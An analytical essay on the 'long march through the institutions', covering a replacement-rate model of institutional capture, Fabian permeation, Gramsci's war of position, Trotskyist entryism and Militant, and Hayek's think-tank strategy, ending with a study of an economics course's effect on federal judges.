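# The long march through the institutions: gradual capture as a political strategy, and how AI could change it

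## What gradual capture is, and how long it takes by arithmetic

The long march through the institutions is a strategy for changing a society over several decades from inside its schools, courts, newspapers and ministries. The West German student activist Rudi Dutschke coined the phrase in about 1967, and American writers on both the left and the right now use it, mostly to accuse the other side. *The Socialist Long March Is Speeding Ahead* (Talgo, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, applies it to socialist gains in elections and institutions. *The Right's Partners in Weaponized Policymaking*, in the left-wing magazine The Nation, applies it to a network of conservative think tanks. *The importance of capturing castles*, a column on the right-wing site The Blaze, accuses progressives of such a march and then urges conservatives to begin one, arguing that institutions outlast every election.

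An institution, in this sense, is a lasting organisation with its own rules, staff and authority. Institutional capture is a state in which an institution's decisions regularly serve one movement's aims instead of its stated purpose. This definition adapts one from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which defines regulatory capture as the consistent diversion of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To cover institutions such as universities and newspapers, the definition used here replaces "public interest" with "stated purpose" and omits intent. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, admits that the public interest is hard to define, and suggests reading it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. A charter or an editorial code can show the purpose of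 other institutions in the same way. The definition omits intent because an institution can come to favour one movement without anyone intending it, and whether someone did intend it is a separate question that requires evidence.

### Four activities under one name

People who talk about a long march often don't distinguish between open persuasion, open recruitment and placement, covert infiltration, and takeover from above by an elected government.

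Open persuasion means using argument and campaigning to change the minds of people who already hold posts, or of the public they answer to. It can take as long as gradual capture. The American women's suffrage movement took more than seventy years to win the Nineteenth Amendment, according to The Contrarian's *The Long Game*. Judges or editors who change course because an argument convinced them may still be serving their institution's stated purpose, and a definition of capture that included such cases would include every successful reform.

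In open recruitment and placement, a movement trains people and helps them get jobs under its own name. The Conservative Partnership Institute, which former senator Jim DeMint founded in 2017, says it has trainees in more than 132 congressional offices, according to The Nation. Parties, unions and churches do much the same. An employer who hires one of these trainees knows, or can easily find out, who trained them.

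In covert infiltration, members of a group hide their allegiance from their employer. This is sometimes part of entryism, in which an organised group joins an organisation to turn it to the group's own aims. A useful test is whether the appointment would have stood if the employer had known about the allegiance. Infiltration is the hardest of the four to establish, because a well-hidden network looks the same from outside as no network at all. A serious claim therefore needs documents, testimony from defectors or court findings.

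An elected government can use its legal powers over budgets, charters and senior appointments at once, so it doesn't need patience or sympathisers on the staff. Rich Lowry, the editor of National Review, described Donald Trump's use of executive power as a "countermarch through the institutions", and The Blaze's *No slow march* (2025) repeats the description with approval. The metaphor is misleading because it suggests the same gradual method. In the blog post *too lazy for long marches*, Alan Jacobs complains that conservatives who resent the left's patient work in the media, arts and universities tend to long for a strongman who would spare them the same effort. His wording is polemical, but he is right that these are separate strategies that need different resources.

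Real cases can combine open placement with takeover from above. American Moment, another part of the Conservative Partnership Institute's network, openly prepares recruits for the executive bureaucracy as well as for Congress, and those recruits could staff such a takeover.

### From recruits to decisions

To complete a long march, a movement must recruit people, place them in posts, gain control over further appointments, change what the institution decides, and shape the next generation of candidates through teaching, training or professional standards. If any step fails, the process stops or lasts no longer than one career. A movement that places people without controlling appointments must win each vacancy afresh, so the gatekeeper, the person or system that decides whom to hire, promote, publish or hear, is especially important. Control of appointments may still change little if the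 new staff keep following precedent, law or the house style. The figure of 132 congressional offices is evidence of placement, but not evidence that the trainees choose their colleagues or that any member of Congress voted differently because of them.

Partial evidence of this kind is common. In a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Philip Wallach notes that most people who allege regulatory capture don't try to establish a well-specified causal claim. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence an open secret in their field, and add that capture varies in degree and kind. Five questions make an allegation about any movement specific enough to check.

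1. Was there a plan? A strategy paper or private letter from before the change counts for more than an opponent's reconstruction after it. A columnist's advice to seize "castles" commits nobody.
2. Was there coordination? People who share an outlook often act alike without any contact. Common funding, training programmes and shared lists of candidates point to something more.
3. Did supporters gain posts? An answer needs a count, a starting date and, ideally, a comparison with similar institutions that the movement left alone.
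4. Did decisions change? Rulings, curricula, news coverage or grants should have moved toward the movement's aims and away from the institution's stated purpose.
5. Do self-selection, generational change or ordinary persuasion explain the result as well? Self-selection means that people of one outlook choose a profession on their own, without anyone placing them there.

Self-selection can make an institution lopsided even when its gatekeepers are impartial. In *Mathematical model of gender bias and homophily in professional hierarchies*, Clifton, Hill and colleagues (2019) modelled men and women rising through the ranks of a profession, where gatekeepers may prefer one sex and applicants may prefer to join levels where they see people like themselves. Suppose women make up 40% of a lower rank, but men are twice as likely to apply for promotion because men fill the rank above. Women are then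 25% of applicants, and an impartial committee will promote 25% women. If the preference for similar company is strong enough, every rank in the model ends up nearly all male or nearly all female even without gatekeeper bias, and which sex dominates depends on the starting shares. Political outlook is harder to see than sex, so the effect is probably weaker in politics, but the mechanism requires only that applicants have some idea who is already inside.

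Generational change can keep raising a group's share of posts after its share of new hires has levelled off. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that women's share of American tenured and tenure-track faculty rose between 2011 and 2020, although their share of new hires did not change significantly in 100 of 107 fields. The rise came from the retirement of older, mostly male cohorts and from changes in hiring before that decade. Anyone who looked only at the rising total would have searched for the cause in the wrong years, and could make the same mistake about a political movement's share of posts.

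### The replacement formula

How quickly supporters can gain posts is partly a matter of arithmetic. The turnover rate, r, is the share of an institution's posts that change hands in a year. The intake share, h, is the share of new appointments that go to the movement's supporters. Let s be the share of all posts that supporters hold, and s0 its value at the start. If the number of posts is constant, every leaver has a successor, and supporters leave at the same rate as everyone else, then next year's share is

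s(t+1) = (1 − r)·s(t) + r·h

The first term counts the supporters who stayed and the second counts those who arrived. Subtracting h from both sides gives s(t+1) − h = (1 − r)·(s(t) − h), so the gap between the movement's share and its intake share shrinks by the factor 1 − r each year. After t years,

s(t) = h − (h − s0)(1 − r)^t

Suppose a movement starts with 5% of posts and wins 60% of appointments in an institution where 4% of posts change hands each year. Its share of posts rises toward 60% but never passes it, and the gap between its share and 60% shrinks by 4% each year. That gap starts at 55 percentage points and has to fall to 10 before supporters hold half the posts. Solving 0.96^t = 10/55 gives about 42 years, or roughly one working life. If 15% of posts change hands each year, it takes 10 or 11 years. A movement that starts with less than half of the posts and wins fewer than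 half of the appointments never reaches half.

Actual turnover rates cover most of that range. Wapman and colleagues recorded 90,978 departures from American faculties over the decade they studied. *Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* (LaBerge, Wapman and colleagues, 2024) followed a very similar population for 1.77 million person-years. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 5% to 6% of faculty left each year. *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026) reports that 192,562 people left the US federal civil service in 2024, about 8% of the staff. In 2025, 348,219 left, or about 15%.

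An intake share of 60% is a strong assumption for a movement with one post in twenty. Someone at the gate must already be on its side, or the profession must attract its supporters for reasons of its own; the formula gives the same result either way, which is why a count of posts cannot settle the question of self-selection. A weaker assumption is that insiders merely favour their own, so that the intake share depends on how many insiders there are:

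h = s + a·s(1 − s)

Here a measures the strength of the favouritism. At a = 0, new appointments mirror the existing staff and nothing changes. Setting a = 1 is equivalent to drawing two candidates at random for each vacancy, from a pool that resembles the present staff, and appointing a supporter whenever there is at least one. A movement that holds 5% of posts then gets a little under 10% of appointments, and one that holds half the posts gets 75%.

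Putting this into the yearly step gives s(t+1) = s(t) + r·a·s(t)(1 − s(t)), an S-shaped logistic curve that rises slowly at first because there are few insiders to do the favouring. With a = 1 and 4% turnover, the movement takes about 74 years to grow from 5% to 50%. About 60 of those years pass before its share of the intake reaches 60%, the share the other movement had from the beginning.

Years for a movement to go from 5% to 50% of posts:

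| Turnover rate | Comparable case | Supporters get 60% of appointments | Supporters get all appointments | Insiders favour their own (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Worked example | 42 | 16 | 74 |
| 5.5% | US faculty, 2011–2020 | 30 | 11 | 54 |
| 8% | US federal service, 2024 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| 15% | US federal service, 2025, had every leaver had a successor | 10–11 | 4 | 20 |

Control of appointments therefore matters more than the number of posts a movement holds at the start. At 4% turnover, a movement that starts with no posts but wins 60% of appointments holds half of all posts after about 44 years. A movement that starts with 15% of posts but only favours its own people when filling posts also needs about 44 years.

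Research on women in universities supports the same conclusion, though it concerns sex and not politics. LaBerge and colleagues found that in about 90% of 111 fields, hiring changed women's share of the faculty more than departures did. In their 40-year projections, women's share rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points under current patterns, by 4.5 points if men and women left at equal rates, and by 16.7 points if women's share of new hires grew by half a point every year and departure patterns did not change.

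### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that every leaver has a successor was far from true of the US federal government in 2025. Federal agencies hired only 116,912 people that year, DeSilver reports, about one for every three who left. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports a similar ratio for 22 large agencies, with nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 hires. A purge makes room for newcomers only if agencies fill the empty posts. On DeSilver's figures, a movement that started the year with 5% of federal posts and made up 60% of new hires would have reached about 11% in 2024, an ordinary year, but only about 8% in 2025, although far more people left.

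Turnover is also unsteady. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that federal departures from January to August 2026 were back at about their usual rate, while hiring was still about a quarter below normal. (An AI system that does the work of a post has no turnover rate in this sense, since its developer can retrain every copy at once.)

Seniority slows capture further because newcomers mostly start at the bottom, where they decide little. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) forecasts that women and men would reach equal numbers across all faculty ranks 30 to 40 years after reaching equal numbers among new assistant professors. *A differential-equation model shows the proximate cause of the glass ceiling* (2019) covers any two groups in a hierarchy with secure tenure. In that model, promotion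 rates control who holds the top posts in the long run. A movement might fill half an institution and still hold few of the posts that matter. It might also succeed with very few people if one of them is the editor or chairs the appointments board.

Defection can lower the maximum share of posts that supporters can reach. If supporters leave at 6% a year and everyone else at 4%, supporters who make up 60% of recruits will hold only 50% of posts in the long run. Thomas, Poole and Herbers (2015), in *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties*, found a similar effect at one large American research university, where women resigned more often than men. If the patterns they observed continued, women's share would level off at 37% at best. Each of their cohorts had fewer than 30 women assistant professors, though, and the much larger data of LaBerge and colleagues suggest that unequal departure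 rates usually matter less than hiring. Institutions that recruit rapidly may be more prone to this problem. Haddad reports that three in ten of the new officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, an agency that grew by more than a third in 2025, have already left.

The comparison with sex is weakest here because people can change their minds while staying in the same job. Even small rates of conversion have large effects. The earlier example of a movement with 5% of posts, 60% of appointments and 4% turnover takes about 42 years to reach half the posts. If the movement also persuades 1% of its remaining colleagues each year, it takes about 25 years. If instead 2% of its own supporters drift away each year, perhaps because they adopt the institution's habits, its share stalls at about 40%. Persuasion is therefore a serious rival explanation for any rapid change inside an institution,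 and loss of conviction is a serious obstacle to any plan for capturing one.

Resistance is the hardest to put into an equation because it depends on what opponents notice and when. The Contrarian recounts that after Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election, conservatives concluded that if progressives could build institutions capable of transforming America, so could they. Opponents can also rewrite the appointment rules, cut the budget, or win an election and take control from above. Suppose they notice after 20 years, when the movement in the worked example holds about 36% of posts, and limit its share of intake to 30% from then on. Its share of posts then falls back toward 30% and never reaches half.

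## 1884 to 1937: Fabian permeation and Gramsci's theory of hegemony

A movement with a few hundred members can't fill enough posts to take over anything large. The Fabian Society, which a group of middle-class Londoners founded in January 1884, therefore tried to influence people who already held power. Its members wanted public ownership of land and industry, and expected to achieve it through elections and legislation. As The Victorian Web explains, they took their name from the Roman general Fabius, who used delaying tactics against Hannibal's army instead of attacking it head-on. Their method, permeation, meant supplying ideas and advice to people in power, whatever their party. In a statement of 1896, which Downing quotes in *Permeating politics*, the Society promised to put pressure on existing forces while "caring nothing by what name any party calls itself".

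### How the society worked

The society had 173 members in 1890, 640 in 1893 and 730 in 1904. Membership peaked at 2,804 in 1913, when the United Kingdom had about 45 million people. Edward Pease, the society's secretary for most of that time, gives these membership figures in *The History of the Fabian Society* (1916). Local societies had about 500 more members in 1913. For many years the society deliberately kept itself small. Applicants in London needed a proposer and a seconder, and first had to attend two meetings as visitors.

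The Fabians made up for their small numbers with output. In the year to spring 1892 they gave 3,339 lectures and distributed 378,281 tracts, most of them four-page leaflets. Authors had to defend each tract before a members' meeting, which could demand changes. Some tracts set out statistics in support of a reform. Others listed questions for voters to put to candidates, or explained a new law in plain language. One of these, a penny guide to the Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897, sold more than 120,000 copies in a year.

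The Fabians also wrote material for politicians. In 1889 they published an Eight Hours Bill in proper parliamentary form. In April 1891, a few hours before the Commons debated a Liberal bill to let leaseholders buy their freeholds, every member of Parliament received a Fabian leaflet against it. A group of Radicals on the Liberal side opposed the bill, and it was defeated by 13 votes. Pease presents this as a success but offers no evidence that the leaflet changed anyone's vote.

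The playwright Bernard Shaw gave Pease a less dignified example. Sidney Webb, a Colonial Office clerk who became the society's chief policy writer, handed Shaw a set of resolutions for a new Liberal programme. Shaw had talked his way onto the executive of a tiny Liberal association in London, and he moved the resolutions at a meeting of fewer than twenty people without reading most of them aloud. They passed unanimously. That night a report went to *The Star*, a newspaper where Shaw worked, presenting them as a speech by the local Liberal candidate. Shaw may have embellished the story, but Pease describes the society's general method in similar terms. It decided what people ought to want, then tried to make them want it and "to make it appear that they wanted it". The National Liberal Federation adopted a reform programme at Newcastle in 1891, though Pease admits that nobody can say how much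 of it was due to the Fabians.

The London School of Economics was a longer-term project. Henry Hutchinson, a former clerk to the Derby magistrates, died in 1894 and left between £9,000 and £10,000 to trustees led by Webb, on condition that they spend it within ten years. That August, Webb, his wife Beatrice, Shaw and the political scientist Graham Wallas agreed over breakfast to start a school for the social sciences, and it opened in 1895. According to Pease, the trustees wanted it to teach the best available science, and thought that if this contradicted their own theories, the theories deserved to be discredited. They kept no special control over the school. Its later hiring supports Pease's account, since from 1931 to 1950 it employed the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, who admired socialists' patience but opposed socialism.

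### Webb's permeation and Shaw's

*Fabianism, permeation and Independent Labour* (Bevir, 1996) shows that the two best-known Fabians meant different things by permeation. To Webb, it meant giving expert advice to a political elite, which made a new party unnecessary. He told Pease that nothing happened in England without the consent of a practical, intellectual class in London "not 2000 in number". If he was right, a society with a few hundred members was large enough for this strategy.

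Shaw wanted to draw the Radicals, the more reforming and working-class wing of Liberalism, away from the Liberal Party and into a new one. Socialists would join Radical clubs and Liberal associations to convert the members, and he expected the leaders to resist once they noticed. In 1892 he told the society's first conference that this tactic was "played out", because it had persuaded the members but not the leaders, who had the money.

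The Liberal government of 1892 disappointed even Webb, and in November 1893 he and Shaw published an attack on it, *To Your Tents, O Israel*. The article urged the trade unions to form their own party, raise £30,000 and run fifty parliamentary candidates. It also damaged the access that Webb's method depended on. H. W. Massingham, a Fabian on the *Daily Chronicle*, resigned from the society, and the paper turned against the Fabians. Pease dates the end of simple permeation of the Liberals to this quarrel.

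Webb went back to advising whoever was in office, including Conservatives. Downing reports that when the Fabians claimed credit for parts of the Conservative education legislation of 1902 and 1903, critics on the left and right denounced "Tory Fabianism". Ramsay MacDonald, a former Fabian and later the first Labour prime minister, took the episode as proof that socialism was useless as a practical guide in the hands of bureaucratic experts.

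### The dispute over their influence

Early histories came mostly from insiders. Pease credited the society with freeing English socialism from Marxist dogma and preparing the ground for the Labour Party. Margaret Cole, another leading Fabian, gave a broadly similar account in *The Story of Fabian Socialism* (1961). A majority of the Labour MPs elected in 1945 were members, as were nine cabinet ministers, which seemed to support this account. But ambitious Labour politicians had good reason to join by then, so the high membership may have been due more to the society's appeal than to its success in converting people to its views.

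Historians lowered their estimates of the Fabians' influence in the 1960s. McBriar's *Fabian Socialism and English Politics* (1962) examined the society's dealings with London government, the Liberals and the labour parties up to 1918, and found far less influence than the society had claimed. Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, went further in "The Fabians Reconsidered" (1964). According to the summary in Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2018), he argued that there had never been much British Marxism for the Fabians to defeat, that they had opposed an independent workers' party until their other projects failed, and that governments respected the Webbs' research but rarely adopted their proposals. He attributed their reputation to good publicity; a tenth of the male members in 1892 were journalists.

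Hobsbawm was partisan too. Downing (2014), in *Fabians and 'Fabianism'*, places him in a Marxist tradition of contempt for the Fabian Society that goes back at least to the Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky, who in 1925 called its writings useless and boring. Bevir's reassessment is less partisan. He argues that because the leading Fabians disagreed about permeation, the society neither simply promoted nor simply opposed the Independent Labour Party, a socialist party founded in 1893. This corrects Hobsbawm on what the Fabians wanted, but it doesn't restore Pease's claim, because Shaw's wish for a workers' party isn't evidence that he brought one about.

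### London as a test case

London is the best place to look for Fabian capture, since the society concentrated its efforts there and the London County Council, created in 1889, had no established practices to overcome. The Progressives, an alliance of Liberals, Radicals and labour men, ran the council from its first election until 1907, and their policy resembled the Fabians'.

The society certainly had a plan. Before the first election it circulated questions that committed candidates to specific reforms. *Facts for Londoners* followed later in 1889, with 55 pages of statistics and proposals for public ownership of water, gas, trams and docks. Webb's book *The London Programme* came out in 1891. The coordination is just as easy to document, because the society did it in public. It sent its list of more than a hundred lecturers to the city's political clubs, and Fabian councillors worked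 as a group with the trade unionists.

But the society held few seats on the council. No Fabian represented it on the first council. In 1892 voters elected six Fabians and the council chose a seventh as an alderman, which gave the society about 5% of the 137 seats. Most of the seven owed their places to trade unions or other organisations. Webb, whom Pease calls "a Fabian and nothing else", had influence beyond his one seat because he chaired the council's Technical Education Board for eight years and used it to extend secondary and higher education to working Londoners.

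It is harder to establish whether the Fabians changed the council's decisions. Pease says Progressive policy was largely the same as the society's, but the Progressives had already won power without any Fabian councillors. Birmingham, by comparison, had taken over its gas and water in the 1870s, before the society existed, because public management was convenient and profitable. Pease rejects the legend that Fabians caused the spread of municipal ownership, and wonders whether they slowed it in London by turning a business question into a battle over socialism. He leaves their effect on Progressive policy for others to judge.

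Persuasion explains most of the rest. Londoners elected Progressive councils in the same years they sent mainly Conservatives to Parliament, so they seem to have wanted the Progressive programme in particular. A council that carries out the policy its voters chose is serving its stated purpose. The Fabians probably influenced London, most clearly in education, but the record doesn't show capture.

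The Liberal welfare reforms of 1906 to 1914 are an even weaker example of permeation. Pease thinks a paper by Webb probably helped persuade the government not to exclude paupers permanently from old-age pensions. The society campaigned for the outright defeat of the largest measure, the National Insurance Bill of 1911, but failed. The Webbs' scheme for replacing the Poor Law, the Minority Report of 1909, won wide publicity, but no government adopted it as a whole.

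### Gramsci's explanation of a defeat

Webb assumed that intelligent people in power would yield to good arguments. Antonio Gramsci, who led the Italian Communist Party in the mid-1920s, wanted to know why so many people accepted the arguments of those who ruled them. The Bolsheviks had seized the Russian state in 1917, and communists expected richer countries to follow, but risings in Germany failed and a soviet republic in Hungary soon collapsed. Workers in northern Italy occupied their factories in September 1920 but then gave them back, and two years later Mussolini became prime minister. His police arrested Gramsci in 1926. Between 1929 and 1935, mostly in prison, Gramsci wrote the fragments known as the *Prison Notebooks*. He died in 1937, and editors published them later.

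His explanation depends on civil society, by which he usually meant the churches, schools, newspapers, unions and clubs that shape people's beliefs. In Russia, he wrote, "the State was everything, civil society was primordial and gelatinous", so seizing the ministries was enough to take the country. He compared the state in Western Europe to a mere outer ditch, with civil society as the system of fortresses behind it. Revolutionaries there might seize the ministries and still face a population that thought the old order natural, with thousands of organisations able to rebuild it.

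Gramsci called this kind of rule hegemony. It rests on consent, because the ruling group's ideas pass for common sense, though the group keeps force in reserve for those who refuse. Gramsci thought a group that wants to lead others also has to take account of their interests and make real concessions, as long as these don't threaten the basis of its own power. Employers might accept shorter hours, for example, but not the loss of their factories.

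Gramsci therefore used two military terms to distinguish political strategies. A war of manoeuvre is a rapid assault on the state, as in Russia in 1917. A war of position resembles the trench fighting of the First World War. A movement contests civil society over a long period, and must lead much of the population before it tries to govern. Gramsci warned against taking comparisons between war and politics too literally. He differed from the Fabians, whose timetable looks similar, because he still expected a communist party to direct the whole effort and eventually take the state.

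Gramsci thought the work of persuasion fell to intellectuals, by which he meant anyone whose job is to organise, teach or explain. He argued that every major class produces its own "organic" intellectuals as it develops. Industrial capitalism, for example, needed engineers, managers, economists and commercial lawyers, who spread its outlook along with their skills. "Traditional" intellectuals, such as priests and professors, belong to older institutions and think of themselves as independent of any class. A rising movement has to win some of them over, and it will do so faster if it also trains its own organisers. Gramsci therefore cared more about forming new leaders among workers than about finding jobs for communists in existing universities.

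A ruling group can also recruit from its opposition. Gramsci called this *trasformismo*, a term from Italian parliamentary politics, where governments after unification stayed in power by drawing opposition deputies into their majorities one at a time. He thought whole groups crossed over later. Each convert brings some of the opposition's ideas into government, but the opposition loses a leader. John Burns is a British example. He helped lead the London dock strike of 1889, sat with the Progressives on the county council, and entered a Liberal cabinet in 1905. A Fabian might have seen his career as successful permeation, but on Gramsci's account the Liberals had absorbed him.

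That ambiguity makes the theory hard to test. A concession can show that a movement is winning, or that the ruling group is keeping consent by giving up very little. Quiet acceptance can come from belief, fear or the lack of a better option. Gramsci gives good reasons to look at schools and newspapers, but showing who influenced whom still requires evidence about particular decisions.

### Where hegemony lies

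Perry Anderson, then editor of the *New Left Review*, made a more basic objection in "The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci" (1976). He found three incompatible accounts in the notebooks of where hegemony and coercion lie. In the first, hegemony belongs to civil society and coercion to the state. In the second, the state and civil society each exercise both, so that schools and courts alike teach people how to behave. In the third, the state includes civil society, so there is no boundary between them.

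Anderson thought each version failed. The first leaves out parliament. Western voters believe they govern themselves, and he thought this belief, which the state itself creates through elections, secures more consent than any newspaper or church. The second places coercion in civil society as well as the state, although in a modern country the state has a legal monopoly on it. The third makes it hard to distinguish a liberal democracy, with independent unions and newspapers, from a fascist regime that has abolished them. He also feared that a war of position could become an excuse for never confronting the state's armed force.

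Defenders of Gramsci reply that Anderson mistook a developing argument for a confused one. Gianni Francioni, in *L'officina gramsciana* (1984), worked out when Gramsci wrote and revised the notes, and showed that Anderson's sequence of positions doesn't follow the order of composition. Peter Thomas, in *The Gramscian Moment* (2009), argues that Gramsci was working toward a single idea in the notes, the "integral state", in which government and civil society are two aspects of one system of power. On this reading, the two are distinct only for analysis, and hegemony operates in both.

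This reading of Gramsci is persuasive, but it makes him less useful as a guide to strategy. If hegemony lay in civil society alone, a movement would know to start with schools and the press. But if hegemony is also exercised through parliament, courts and ministries, success in the universities may achieve little while someone else holds the government.

### Entryism, from Trotsky to Militant

While Gramsci was still writing his notebooks, Trotsky, by then in exile, proposed a much faster strategy to his followers. Far-right leagues rioted in Paris in February 1934, and that summer the French Socialist and Communist parties agreed to act together against fascism. Trotsky's French group had only about a hundred members and risked being left out of the alliance, so he told them to join the Socialist Party. They entered that year as a declared faction with their own newspaper and recruited mainly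 among the young. Within about a year the party had begun to expel them. His American followers repeated this "French turn" in the Socialist Party of America in 1936, and came out the following year with more members than they had taken in.

Trotsky had planned a short stay to recruit for a revolutionary party, and didn't expect to turn the host party into one. Some later Trotskyists stayed in their host parties for decades. The most successful in Britain were the group around *Militant*, a newspaper that Ted Grant, Peter Taaffe and others started in 1964. They described themselves as Labour members who supported a paper, but the Revolutionary Socialist League was behind it. The League had its own subscriptions, full-time organisers and internal discipline, which Labour's rules forbade. Internal documents and former members' testimony, set out in Michael Crick's *Militant* (1984), establish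 that this was covert infiltration in the sense used earlier.

By the early 1970s Militant controlled Labour's youth section, which supplied recruits and soon gave it a seat on the party's national executive. It never came close to controlling the parliamentary party. Two supporters entered the Commons in 1983 and a third in 1987, when Labour had 229 MPs. In Liverpool, Militant supporters were a minority of the Labour councillors, but they dominated the local party organisation that chose candidates and set policy. From 1983 the council built houses and defied the government's limits on spending, and in 1985 it set a budget that could not cover the full year. To gain time, it sent redundancy notices to its 31,000 employees.

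Labour was slow to act. Its national agent, Reg Underhill, reported on the group's organisation in 1975, but the executive let the matter drop, partly because many members remembered and disliked earlier purges of the left. A second inquiry in 1982 found that Militant had broken the party's constitution, and the executive banned the organisation that December. In February 1983 it expelled five members of the newspaper's editorial board, including Grant and Taaffe, but thousands of supporters remained.

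The Liverpool redundancy notices gave the Labour leadership a chance to act against Militant. Neil Kinnock, the party leader, denounced the council at the party conference in October 1985. The executive suspended the Liverpool party, held an inquiry and began expelling its leading figures, among them Derek Hatton, the council's deputy leader. The High Court objected to the same people investigating and judging the accused, so in 1986 Labour set up a separate disciplinary committee. The party expelled Militant's two remaining MPs, Terry Fields and Dave Nellist, in 1991, sixteen years after Underhill's report. By then most of Militant's leaders had decided to leave and organise under their own name, against the advice of Grant, who thought they were throwing away decades of work.

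## 1947 to 2026: the free-market and conservative legal movements

In 1949 Friedrich Hayek was teaching at the London School of Economics, which the Fabians had founded, and he thought socialists were winning the argument almost everywhere. His essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism* explained how this had happened and what supporters of free markets should copy from them.

Hayek wrote that most people get their political ideas from "secondhand dealers in ideas". He meant journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists and cartoonists, as well as scientists and doctors when they speak outside their own fields. These people needn't be original or especially clever. They hear about new ideas before their audience does and choose which to pass on, so an expert they ignore stays unknown. Their employers have limited control over them, because the staff decide the details. Hayek claimed that newspapers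 owned by capitalists and broadcasters owned by conservative governments had moved opinion toward socialism "because this was the conviction of the personnel".

He thought most socialist intellectuals held honest convictions, and that their numbers were largely due to self-selection rather than to anyone planting them. Able people who were content with society could go into business or government, but for those who were discontented, writing and teaching offered the best route to influence. Socialism also gave them a future society to imagine, while free-market thinkers had won their main demands in the nineteenth century and had since become absorbed in details.

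Hayek argued that conservatives had repeatedly tried and failed to persuade individual voters, while parties of the left had concentrated on the intellectuals. He therefore advised his own side to concentrate on intellectuals too, with a programme bold enough to interest them and without worrying about what was politically possible that year. He offered no measurements, and his claim that ideas spread almost automatically once the more active intellectuals accept them is much too strong.

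### Think tanks and the crisis of the 1970s

Two years earlier, Hayek had gathered 36 scholars, mostly economists, at the Swiss resort of Mont Pelerin. The Mont Pelerin Society, which grew out of the meeting, said it would avoid party allegiance and propaganda and seek only to exchange ideas among like-minded people. According to Alkire and Ritchie's *Winning Ideas*, Hayek's essay began as a strategy paper for this group. Free-market economists at the time had trouble publishing in mainstream journals or getting tenure at major universities. When Hayek moved to the University of Chicago in 1950, he couldn't get a post in the economics department, and the Volker Fund, an American family foundation, paid his salary in another part of the university. The fund also supported promising students and published books that mainstream publishers didn't want.

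Antony Fisher, an Englishman who had read a condensed version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in Reader's Digest, wanted to go into politics. According to Niemietz's *The IEA begins. The origin story of the “Tufton Street” cabal*, Hayek talked him out of it, warning that a politician who arrived before public opinion had changed would be isolated and outnumbered. Fisher instead made a fortune in chicken farming and used some of it to found the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), which opened in London in 1955.

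The IEA was a counter-institution, a rival body that a movement builds outside existing institutions. Arthur Seldon, who ran its publications, compared it to artillery that would bombard intellectuals with general principles before other groups followed as infantry to argue for particular measures. Its Hobart Papers, short studies of subjects such as housing policy, were popular with Oxford and Cambridge students who had essays to write. The Centre for Policy Studies and the Adam Smith Institute took on the infantry role in the 1970s.

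American business leaders had started the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in 1943 because they feared that wartime price controls might continue after the war. The more combative Heritage Foundation followed in 1973. Fisher later founded the Atlas Foundation, which helped people set up similar institutes abroad, and by 2007 the IEA counted about a hundred of them.

Margaret Thatcher said of the IEA's people, "They were the few, but they were right, and they saved Britain." Admirers of the Fabians had made similar claims about them, and Alkire and Ritchie warn that insiders tend to exaggerate their own importance. Inflation, strikes and slow growth had discredited the previous policies by the time Thatcher took office in 1979. Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist who did most to popularise free markets, compared himself to a rooster, which doesn't make the sun rise, and thought his side's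 job was to keep ideas alive until a crisis came.

Events also didn't follow Hayek's sequence closely. In 1981, 364 British university economists signed a public letter against Thatcher's economic policy, so she had evidently won power without first converting the academics. In Chile, the military coup of 1973 gave economists trained at Chicago their chance. The generals had no free-market programme of their own and adopted the one these economists had ready. The think tanks probably did much to decide which policies were available in a crisis, but nobody can test how much difference they made.

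### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

Henry Manne, an American law professor, ran a campaign whose effects are much easier to measure. In 1976 his Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami, began offering federal judges a two-week economics course at a beach hotel. The center paid all expenses and invited the judges' families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. The lecturers included Friedman and Paul Samuelson, a leading liberal economist. George Priest, another instructor, said Manne kept the liberals to harmless topics. Judges from both parties liked the course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the organisers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

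Ash, Chen and Naidu estimated the course's effect on judges' decisions in *Ideas Have Consequences*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in February 2026. It is the best measurement of the effect of an ideas campaign inside an institution. The researchers compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who attended in other years. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges already differed from the others in how they ruled and in how their rulings were changing.

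Suppose two judges sit on the same appeals court, and one takes the course in 1979 and the other in 1983. If both turn against regulators after 1979, the cause may be a new law or a change in the political mood. If the first judge turns further than the second, the difference may be due to the course. In simplified form, the model is

vote = judge + court and year + γ · (1 after the course, 0 before) + error

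The first term accounts for each judge's usual leanings, and the second accounts for whatever affected the whole court that year. Any change after attendance that these terms don't explain is γ. Courts assign cases largely at random, so judges who attended heard similar cases to their colleagues. Manne admitted judges first come, first served, partly to avoid accusations of recruiting the judges his donors wanted to reach. Demand exceeded places from 1977 until the late 1980s, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended was partly luck.

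After the course, appeals judges became about 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, although the course didn't focus on criminal law. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and not statistically significant for drug offences. Ash and colleagues connect the weaker result for drug offences with the views of instructors such as Friedman, who liked to open his lectures with the case for legalising drugs. Judges also used more economic language in their opinions, but this effect faded after a few years, while the change in votes on agencies persisted.

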